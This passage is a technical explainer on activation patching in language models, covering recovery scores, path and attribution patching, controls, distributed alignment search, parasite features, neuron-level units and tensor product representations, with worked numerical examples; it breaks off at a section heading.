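The swap moved the output 70% of the way to the donor's, a score of 0.7. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means full recovery, though scores can fall outside that range. The score becomes unstable if the base and donor runs have nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator, which is the gap between the two, is then close to zero.

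In the example, the donor answer also overtakes the base answer, since +1.5 is above zero. Suppose instead that swapping either of two attention heads moves the difference only from −2 to −0.5. Each swap recovers 0.3 without flipping the answer. If their effects add up, swapping both heads moves the difference to +1 and flips the answer, but a search that counted only flips from single swaps would have discarded both heads.

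Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because each component adds to the residual stream, so its contribution to the logits is roughly additive. Taking the difference also cancels out any effect that raises the logits of all names equally. The main weakness is that a swap that breaks the model can look partly successful. In the example above, a swap that wiped out any preference between the two answers would give a logit difference of 0 and a recovery score of 0.4, even if it had transferred nothing from the donor. Looking at each answer's logit or probability separately helps catch this.

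Probabilities are easier to understand but distort the size of effects. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The remaining common score is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the intact run's distribution *P* and the patched run's distribution *Q*, it is

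$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token *t*. This picks up changes that a comparison of two answers would miss, including many that have nothing to do with the task. Flip rates and interchange intervention accuracy are more useful for confirming a hypothesis, when the question is whether the network actually gives the predicted answer.

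### How much the choices changed the results in 2023

Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic comparison of these options in 2023, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They tested only the restoring direction. In GPT-2 XL, they restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject, such as a landmark. When they corrupted the input with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead swapped in a similar subject, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, replacement gave sharper results than noise.

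Results from the name-completion task suggest why the methods disagree. In ordinary runs, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After noise, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Replacing a name switched the two names' roles but left the heads working as usual. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide them recovered the full logit difference (a score of 1.04) after a name replacement, but only 0.49 of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise puts the network in an off-distribution state.

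The choice of score also affected the results. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small works against the correct answer, so restoring it should lower that answer's probability. But in the corrupted run that probability was already only 0.03 on average, so it couldn't fall by more than that. The head scored −0.022 by probability, just short of the detection threshold of about −0.027, but it was detectable by logit difference. In the factual task, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

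Restoring several layers at once also exaggerated the peak. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A joint effect can't be attributed to the group's middle layer alone.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens with similar ones where possible and using logit differences as the score. Thavarasa and Sukumar do both and also measure flip rates. Garg and Beck restore clean activations in models of up to 32 billion parameters and measure how this changes the correct token's logit.

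### Restricting the change to one route

An ordinary swap affects every later component that reads from the site. Swapping *A* therefore changes the answer whether *A* influences the output only through *B*, or acts directly and *B* merely amplifies the effect. Path patching separates these cases by sending the change along one route at a time.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the name-completion task, introduced a version for testing whether one attention head, the sender, affects a particular later component, the receiver:

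1. Run the base and donor inputs and save their activations.
2. Run the base again with the sender's donor activation. Hold all other attention heads at their base values, but let the MLPs recompute. Save the value the receiver would now have.
3. Run the base once more, inserting only that saved value at the receiver, and measure the change in logit difference.

Holding the other attention heads fixed blocks indirect routes through them. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" route here can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

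Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of routes. They write a small two-layer network with a separate copy of the input for each route:

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. To test the route through *f*₀ and then *f*₁, the experimenter gives *x*₃ the donor value and leaves the others at the base value. For example, suppose *f*₀ doubles its input, *f*₁ triples its input, the base value is 1 and the donor value is 3. The ordinary output is 12. Replacing the output of *f*₀ everywhere gives 28. Changing only the route through *f*₁ gives 24, and changing only the direct route from *f*₀ to the output gives 16. The total increase is 16, of which 12 comes through *f*₁ and 4 comes through the direct route.

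Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test accounts of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Under one account, these heads get the content they copy straight from the token. This account explained 64.1% of the heads' effect on the loss. Adding eight routes that pass through first-layer heads at the same position raised the figure to 86.2%. The number of possible routes doubles with every layer in a network like the one above, so researchers usually find promising sites with ordinary swaps first.

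### Estimating swaps from gradients

Testing every component exactly takes a separate run for each one on each prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient (how quickly the score changes as each activation changes). With *M* for the score, *a* for the base activation and δ for the difference between the donor and base activations, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect as

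$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{higher-order terms}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. *H* contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. If *M*(*a*) = *a*² and a swap changes *a* from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8, but attribution patching gives 4 because it omits the second-order term, which is also 4.

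Real errors can be just as serious. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found that the average error for the five most important components varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 19.8% on name completion and 53.2% on factual recall. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate.

Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change. *AtP* (2024) had already identified two ways that estimates miss important components. When attention is almost entirely on one token, its gradient is very small, even though a full swap might redirect it. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the estimate. Garg and Beck found that gradients accurately predicted the effect of moving an activation a quarter of the way to its corrupted value. The predictions were much less accurate for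 a full replacement on the examples where the model failed to recover from the corruption.

Zhang and Wang's second-order correction, applied in five steps, cut Llama's error on name completion to 3.5% but left it at 48.7% on factual recall. By their count, this version takes ten backward passes per head. An exact swap needs only one forward run per head, so it may well avoid the error with less computation.

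In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use exact swaps to correct the estimates. They test a small sample of components, find the median error and adjust the untested estimates by that amount. They use the remaining exact swaps on the components with the largest estimated effects. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. The reduction was 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, where they measured about 1% of the neurons.

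They also tried learning corrections from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B. For π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between gradient estimates and exact effects (0.089). A sensible approach is to shortlist components with attribution patching, then run exact swaps on the shortlist and on some randomly chosen components that the estimates ranked low.

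### Controls

Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing. Testing this catches hooks attached to the wrong place and activations saved in the wrong format. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which copies activations between runs with original and swapped names, reports a difference of exactly 0.0 for this test.

A random change of the same size shows how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) swapped activations between versions of the same question that gave different descriptions of the penalty for consulting an expert. They measured how far each swap moved the model toward asking for help, then subtracted how far a random change of equal size moved it. Thavarasa and Sukumar apply the same idea to a single direction in the activation vector. Patching along the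 direction they had learned for whether the condition was true recovered 0.67 of the difference, compared with 0.03 for a random direction.

An unrelated donor is a more realistic comparison, since its activation comes from an ordinary run. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiment, unrelated donors flipped about 4% of answers. A donor can also share one property with the real donor. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule with completely different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from content that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The study also patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The effect is attributed to the circuit only if the matching donor outperforms both controls.

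Patching random heads can have a surprisingly large effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looked at cases where a suggested answer in the prompt had changed a model's choice. Patching three heads that attend to the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 such changes, but patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10. With the later heads that pass the effect on frozen, the random set reversed only 3. Those later heads evidently carry information from many sources, so the route through them isn't specific to the three heads that attend to the suggestion.

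A flip should count only if the model still puts reasonable probability on the permitted answers. If a swap leaves "dog" with 2% and "cat" with 1%, the model has mostly stopped doing the task, so it means little that "dog" is ahead. Thavarasa and Sukumar require the two answers to total at least 0.30 probability. Under this rule, random vectors of matching size flipped only about 2% of answers. You et al. set the minimum at 0.5 for their five permitted responses.

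The model also has to be able to do the task before the swap. Thavarasa and Sukumar require a base accuracy of at least 85% and drop any item where the model gets a donor prompt wrong, since the activation from that prompt can't be expected to carry the right content.

Searching many sites and reporting only the best one makes even a weak effect look stronger. You et al. therefore chose their layers on 128 questions, then ran the main test on 512 others. They required each effect to appear in both directions and corrected for the number of tests. Only 18 of their 36 comparisons passed.

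## Choosing the unit to exchange

After choosing the inputs and the score, an experimenter has to decide how much of the network's state to copy. In BERT, for example, the vector at one token position holds 768 numbers. A swap can replace all of them, one of them, or a quantity that combines many of them. Swapping a smaller unit generally supports a more specific claim if it succeeds, but rules out less if it fails.

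| Unit | What a success shows | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Something in the vector is enough to change the answer as predicted | The relevant content is at another site, or other sites hold copies |
| Attention head's output | What this head adds carries the relevant content | Other heads supply the same content |
| Single neuron | One number carries enough of the variable to control the answer | The variable takes up many neurons |
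| Sparse-autoencoder feature | A feature learned without the hypothesis controls the answer | The autoencoder split the variable between features or lost it |
| Direction chosen in advance | One combination of neurons carries the variable | The variable lies along another direction or needs several |
| Learned subspace | Some set of directions controls the answer on the tested pairs | The search failed, the subspace was too small, or the site doesn't hold the variable in this form |

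A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers train it on the activations alone, without using the hypothesis. They do use the hypothesis when searching for a learned subspace, which makes it the most powerful unit in the table but also the one with which they can most easily fool themselves.

### Why a whole-vector swap doesn't isolate a variable

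Swapping a whole vector replaces everything in it, so the swap can succeed without isolating any variable. A multiple-choice task in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), shows the problem. One prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and offers brown as option D. The hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right option (fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position.

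Suppose the donor prompt labels its options Q, R, S and T, and the right answer is R, the second option. If the site holds the answer's position, the swap should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base prompt. If the site holds the answer's letter, the model should answer R. In Llama-3.1-8B, whole-vector swaps produced the answer predicted for the letter 100% of the time at the best layer for that variable, and the answer predicted for the position 68% of the time at the best layer for position. Averaged over all layers, the figures were 77% and 46%. Whole-vector swaps can therefore find layers where one variable determines the model's answer, but they can't separate the two variables in a layer that holds both.

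For example, a model's vector for a city can carry its country, continent and language. To test one of these attributes, the benchmark asks about it in half of the prompts, where the swap should change the answer, and about another attribute in the other half, where the answer should stay the same. Replacing the whole vector for Paris with the one for Tokyo changes all three attributes, so it should be right on only about half of the prompts, roughly the same as a swap that did nothing. Whole-vector swaps averaged between 45% and 53% accuracy, depending on the model and the attribute.

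Swapping individual attention heads is more selective. In GPT-2 small, four heads make the model less likely to complete "Bob gave a drink to" with the repeated name, "Bob". Mueller and colleagues looked for separate heads carrying the repeated name's position and its identity. The best division assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity to head 8.10. Using learned parts of the heads' outputs instead of whole heads reduced the mean squared error between the predicted and actual effects on the logits from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. This suggests that position and identity are only partly separated by head.

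### Distributed alignment search

The simplest unit that can combine neurons is a direction. Let *d* be a vector of length 1 pointing along it. A swap along *d* changes only that component of the base activation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + d\,\big(d\cdot(h_{\text{donor}}-h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

Everything at right angles to *d* keeps its base value. A subspace swap does the same for several directions at once.

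Finding the right directions is harder. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns them from the swaps themselves:

1. Choose a site and the number of dimensions, *k*, to assign to the variable. Start with a random rotation *R*.
2. Run the base and donor inputs. Multiply both activations by *R* to express them in rotated coordinates.
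3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the donor.
4. Multiply the result by the inverse of *R* to return to the original coordinates, and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the output with the counterfactual answer from the algorithm, and adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The last three steps repeat over many pairs, with both activations re-expressed each time *R* changes. If *P* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the exchange is

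$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P\,R\,h_{\text{donor}} + (I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The training minimises the total error over base inputs *x* and donor inputs *x′*:

$$\min_R \sum_{(x,x')} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_R(x,x'),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(H,x,x',V)\big)$$

Here *N*<sub>R</sub>(*x*, *x′*) is the network's output after the exchange, and IntInv is the algorithm's answer after the same swap of its variable *V*. CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the counterfactual answer a high probability. The experimenter can test several variables together by assigning each one its own block of coordinates, and can take each block from a different donor.

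An example from the 2023 work needs only two hidden units. The task is the same as in the *Inducing Causal Structure* example, to answer "true" (1) only if both inputs are true, and the hidden units again mix the two inputs:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

It answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, and is right on all four inputs. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the layer simply turns the input vector by 20 degrees. DAS can find the rotation that turns it back:

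$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2$$

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor, we can test for a variable that represents the first input. The algorithm gets "true" for the first input from the donor and "true" for the second from the base, so the answer should be "true".

| State | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *y*₁, *y*₂ | *h*₁ + *h*₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 | 0.60 | false |
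| Donor | 0.60, 1.28 | 1, 1 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the donor's *h*₁ | 0.60, 0.94 | 0.88, 0.68 | 1.54 | false |
| Base with the donor's *y*₁ | 0.60, 1.28 | 1, 1 | 1.88 | true |

Swapping the rotated coordinate gives the right answer where swapping the neuron does not. Over all 16 ordered pairs and both variables, rotated swaps match the algorithm in all 32 cases and neuron swaps in 30. A researcher who tried only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network has no separate variable for each input.

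The main experiment used a small trained network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. It should answer "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but "false" for (A, B, C, C), where only one does. The hypothesis was that the network checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The best groups of neurons from a brute-force search reached 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%. Under a rival hypothesis, in which the network stores only the identity of the first object, DAS stayed near chance, at roughly 50%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, so the 100% may be slightly inflated.

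DAS also scored 100% at BERT's ninth layer on the one-word entailment task from Geiger and colleagues' 2020 study. The team then trained a second rotation inside the learned subspace to test whether it contained smaller parts. The subspace split almost perfectly (97% to 98%) into the identities of the two words, so it was closer to a record of both words, such as "dance" and "move", than to a representation of the relation between them. The same test on the equality network scored about 50%, so that subspace did seem to hold the relation itself, a difference that the initial 100% scores did not reveal.

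### How the methods rank

*MIB* compares five ways to choose the unit, using the same models, inputs and algorithms. DAS learns its directions from the counterfactual answers. Three others start with ready-made candidates and train a mask to pick the useful ones. The candidates are the activation's coordinates, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or sparse-autoencoder features. The fifth swaps the whole vector.

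The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for three variables in Llama-3.1-8B, as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Unit | Position of the right option | City's continent | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
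| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average on nearly every task and model, unsurprisingly, since it is the only method that fits its units to the algorithm. But other methods sometimes score higher at the best layer. For the answer to school science questions in Gemma-2-2B, the best-layer score was 94% with DAS, 99% with selected coordinates and 100% with the whole vector.

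Autoencoder features generally did no better than raw coordinates, even though autoencoders are designed to find more meaningful units. But the benchmark specifies each variable in advance, so it doesn't measure how well autoencoders reveal variables that nobody has thought of.

The carried 1 in two-digit addition was the hardest variable to locate. A model could add the schoolbook way, adding 1 to the tens if the ones digits add up to more than 9. Every method for locating this variable performed at chance in Gemma-2-2B and weakly in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have this variable, or may represent it in a nonlinear way that no rotation can isolate.

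### Swaps that work through the wrong pathway

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a subspace is the one the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a subspace can have the same effect on the output as changing a variable, even though it works by activating a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

Imagine an activation with two coordinates, *u* and *v*. The first is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but raising it would push the model from "is" towards "are". The model normally chooses the verb using information from another site. Now swap from a plural donor (1, 0) into a singular base (−1, 0):

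| Unit exchanged | Result (*u*, *v*) | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | (1, 0) | None |
| *v* | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| Diagonal direction, halfway between *u* and *v* | (0, 1) | Towards "are" |

The donor and base differ by 2 along *u*. A swap along the diagonal adds 1 to *u* and 1 to *v*, and the change in *v* affects the verb. DAS could settle on the diagonal because any direction that yields the counterfactual answer lowers its training error. The table also gives a reason to be suspicious when swapping part of a vector changes the answer but swapping the whole vector doesn't, if the two inputs differ only in the variable of interest.

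Makelov and colleagues conclude that a changed output isn't enough to show that a subspace is faithful, not that subspace swaps are useless. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a swap can be correct even if part of it lies along a direction that later layers ignore. An earlier layer might write the variable along the diagonal, producing (−1, −1) for singular subjects and (1, 1) for plural ones. If later layers read only *v*, the diagonal swap is the correct exchange even though half of it has no effect. The objection seems fair. The question is then whether *v* varies with the subject in ordinary runs, which an experimenter can measure.

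But a misleading swap can also use pathways that are active in ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues trained swaps in Pythia-1B for a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The training succeeded, and swapping in the learned coordinate from "The woman next to the counter" made plural verbs more likely. The model already had one direction that distinguished the subjects' gender and another that controlled the verb's number, and the learned swap connected them. They call this combination a "parasite feature".

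After rotating the activation, their method also applied an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. With a rotation alone, the swap reads the donor and changes the base along the same direction, but a general linear map lets it read along one direction, write along another and magnify the difference between donor and base. For example, suppose that *u* is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and *v* controls the verb. A valid linear map can read *u* + 0.1*v* and add 10 to *v* for each unit of difference. If *v* is equal in the two inputs, the gender gap of 2 shifts *v* by 20. Sutter and colleagues proved that a map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

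This extra flexibility also let them align the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations had failed. For example, putting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Removing the learned two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave an average of 99.12%. The subspace could control the tens digit, but the model could add almost as well without it. This isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts, but it casts doubt on whether the alignment shows how the model normally carries.

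They also moved activations to points across the learned plane and recorded the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, ordinary inputs already lay in the region that produced their own verb form. For the carried 1 and the invented gender rule, the inputs lay together in a region where the output didn't change, and only the swap moved them out of it. A high swap score alone would not have shown this difference.

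### Why an unrestricted map makes the test empty

A slightly more flexible map can create false matches, and a map with no restrictions can create almost any match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task if the map can be any invertible function, linear or not.

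The theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The first three explain why the result is possible. An activation still identifies the exact input, so a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. For each combination of base and donor, it can select an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, even if the network computes none of the algorithm's variables.

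In their experiments, flexible maps could align even networks that did not solve the task. On name completion, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect scores at every stage of training. Linear maps scored higher as the model got better at the task. In the network that compares pairs of objects, DAS had found a difference between layers, but nonlinear maps had nearly perfect scores in all three, so the scores no longer showed where the network kept the two equalities.

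Restricting the map gives the test some content again, because the hypothesis then includes a claim about how the network stores its variables. Requiring a rotation, for example, adds the claim that each variable occupies a linear subspace. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this choice, reporting no known example at the time of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so. Sutter and colleagues put more weight on the evidence for nonlinear encoding and acknowledge that they have no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

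A good test of the map should hold out values of the variable, such as names or cities, as well as individual pairs. The nonlinear maps' high scores on name completion depended on familiar names. The maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but scored poorly when the names were also new.

Another useful comparison is a network of the same size with random weights, on which the experimenter trains the same kind of map. Geiger and colleagues tried this with DAS on random networks that took 16 numbers as input. Accuracy was no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A larger space contains more directions that happen to work, even when the map is only a rotation. If a trained network scores 90% and its random counterpart scores 85%, the 90% is weak evidence of what training produced.

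### Single neurons as units

Learned directions became popular partly because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a combination of neurons that overlaps with others. If networks do this, a single neuron is usually a poor unit to exchange.

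Several works from late 2026 challenge this view. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons studied had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated functions.

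Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when the prompt is a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. Swapping the neuron's activation between these unrelated contexts should preserve its contribution of "John", but this wouldn't show that the neuron represents a program or an evangelist.

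This doesn't conflict with the benchmark, in which learned directions did better than individual coordinates. The 2026 claims are about the hidden units inside MLP blocks, whereas Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of any hidden vector and ran most of their tests in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the two sites probably differ, because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, an MLP neuron may be a reasonable unit to exchange while a coordinate of the residual stream is not.

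An MLP neuron also has a practical advantage. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, it adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the residual stream. If *w* is that vector, swapping the neuron's activation *a* immediately changes the residual stream by

$$\Delta h = (a_{\text{donor}}-a_{\text{base}})\,w$$

Swapping a neuron therefore changes the activations along a single direction, which the model's weights fix before anyone forms a hypothesis. The experimenter can still pick the wrong neurons or search through too many, but can't adjust the direction to fit the counterfactual answers. This removes much of the freedom that made the parasite features possible. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse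 in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

A neuron with one main job may still carry only part of a variable. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A failed single-neuron swap is therefore weak evidence against a hypothesis. Swapping a chosen group of neurons is a better test, and DAS remains the better-supported option in the residual stream, as long as its subspace passes the checks above.

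The choice of donor matters too. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a swap between two weak activations may do nothing even if the neuron is important on other inputs. They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token through a few of its many MLP "experts", increased loss by only 2.9%.

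The groups may need to be larger in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within that 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold.

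## Testing compositionality by exchanging one part and keeping the rest

"Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words, so a network that only added up one vector per word would represent them identically. To tell them apart, a network must also record each word's role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A learned subspace can show that a site holds the identity of the chaser, but not whether the network encodes "cats" the same way when the cats are chasing and when they are being chased. If it does, an experimenter should be able to replace one word in the representation without changing the rest of the sentence.

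### Tensor product representations

Paul Smolensky described a code with this property in 1990. A tensor product representation has a vector for every item, called a filler, and a vector for every position, called a role. To put an item in a position, the code multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role, which gives a table of numbers. It then adds up the tables for all the items. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the sequence 2, 1, 7 as an example:

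$$T(2,1,7)=f_2\otimes r_{\text{1st}}+f_1\otimes r_{\text{2nd}}+f_7\otimes r_{\text{3rd}}$$

Here *f* is a filler, *r* is a role and ⊗ is the tensor product. To see the numbers, take the invented fillers *f*₂ = (2, 1), *f*₁ = (1, 3), *f*₇ = (0, 2) and *f*₅ = (4, 1), and the roles (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) for first, second and third place. The sequence becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\3&3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0\\4&5&2\end{pmatrix}$$

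Changing the second item from 1 to 5 means subtracting the middle table and adding the one for 5 in second place. The total change is

$$(f_5-f_1)\otimes r_{\text{2nd}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&3&0\\-2&-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This formula doesn't contain 2 or 7, so the same change turns any sequence with 1 in second place into the same sequence with 5 there. For example, it turns 3, 1, 0 into 3, 5, 0.

The items overlap in the total. For example, the 5 in the bottom row is 3 from the second item plus 2 from the third. Swapping single coordinates would therefore disturb other items, which the edit above avoids. Each item is still exactly recoverable if no role vector is a linear combination of the others. Multiplying the total by (0, 1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the second role and 0 with the other two, returns (1, 3), the filler for 1.

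A network's activations need not look like such a table. Researchers allow for this by fitting a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b* along with the fillers and roles:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(T)+b$$

where vec writes the table out as one long vector. The constant cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, so the change still depends only on the old item, the new item and the position.

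A network that gave each combination, such as "5 in second place", its own unrelated vector and added those vectors up would show the same constant change, so the cancellation alone isn't evidence for the product. Only the product also predicts the vector for "5 in second place" from cases of 5 in other places and of other items in second place.

### From whole encodings to single words

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, looked for this code in recurrent networks, an older type of network that compresses a sequence into one vector. Their networks read up to six digits and had to reproduce them from that vector. The team fitted a tensor product representation to the vectors, then removed the part of the network that reads the digits and gave the fitted vectors to the part that writes out the digits, without further training.

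The results depended on how the team defined the roles. For networks that read from left to right, roles that counted positions from both ends preserved over 99% of the outputs. Roles that counted only from the left preserved 87%, and those that counted only from the right preserved 11%. Networks that combined digits in a tree needed roles based on tree positions. A third type, which read the digits in both directions, didn't fit any of the six schemes, but it reproduced only 83% of sequences correctly in the first place.

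The code was a much less useful description of four networks that encode ordinary sentences. On most tests, giving every word the same role, which ignores word order, worked about as well as any scheme based on position. The networks may have learned little about structure because their training tasks rarely required it.

Replacing a whole encoding shows that the fitted code contains what the rest of the network needs, but not that its parts can be exchanged separately. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a recurrent network that translates commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into turning left twice and then jumping. The network translated 98.47% of its test commands correctly. No hand-written role scheme preserved more than 44% of the outputs, so the team trained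 a second network to find the roles, which raised the figure to 94.83%.

They then edited single words, a technique they call constituent surgery:

1. Run the network on "jump opposite left" and save its encoding.
2. Subtract the fitted vector for "opposite" in its role.
3. Add the fitted vector for "around" in the same role.
4. Let the rest of the network produce the actions.

The output changed to repeatedly turning left and jumping, which is what "jump around left" means. Longer chains of edits also worked with high accuracy, including one that replaced "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk", and several other words in the same encoding.

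Constituent surgery computes the replacement activations from an equation rather than copying them from a donor run, as an ordinary swap would. Soulos and colleagues fitted the equation only to reproduce activations, without using the edited outputs, whereas distributed alignment search trains directly on the counterfactual answers. A successful edit therefore shows that the equation can predict outputs it wasn't fitted to. However, the researchers exchanged only words of the same grammatical type, and they left out "and" and "after" because replacing either one changes the roles of many other words.

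### Editing current language models

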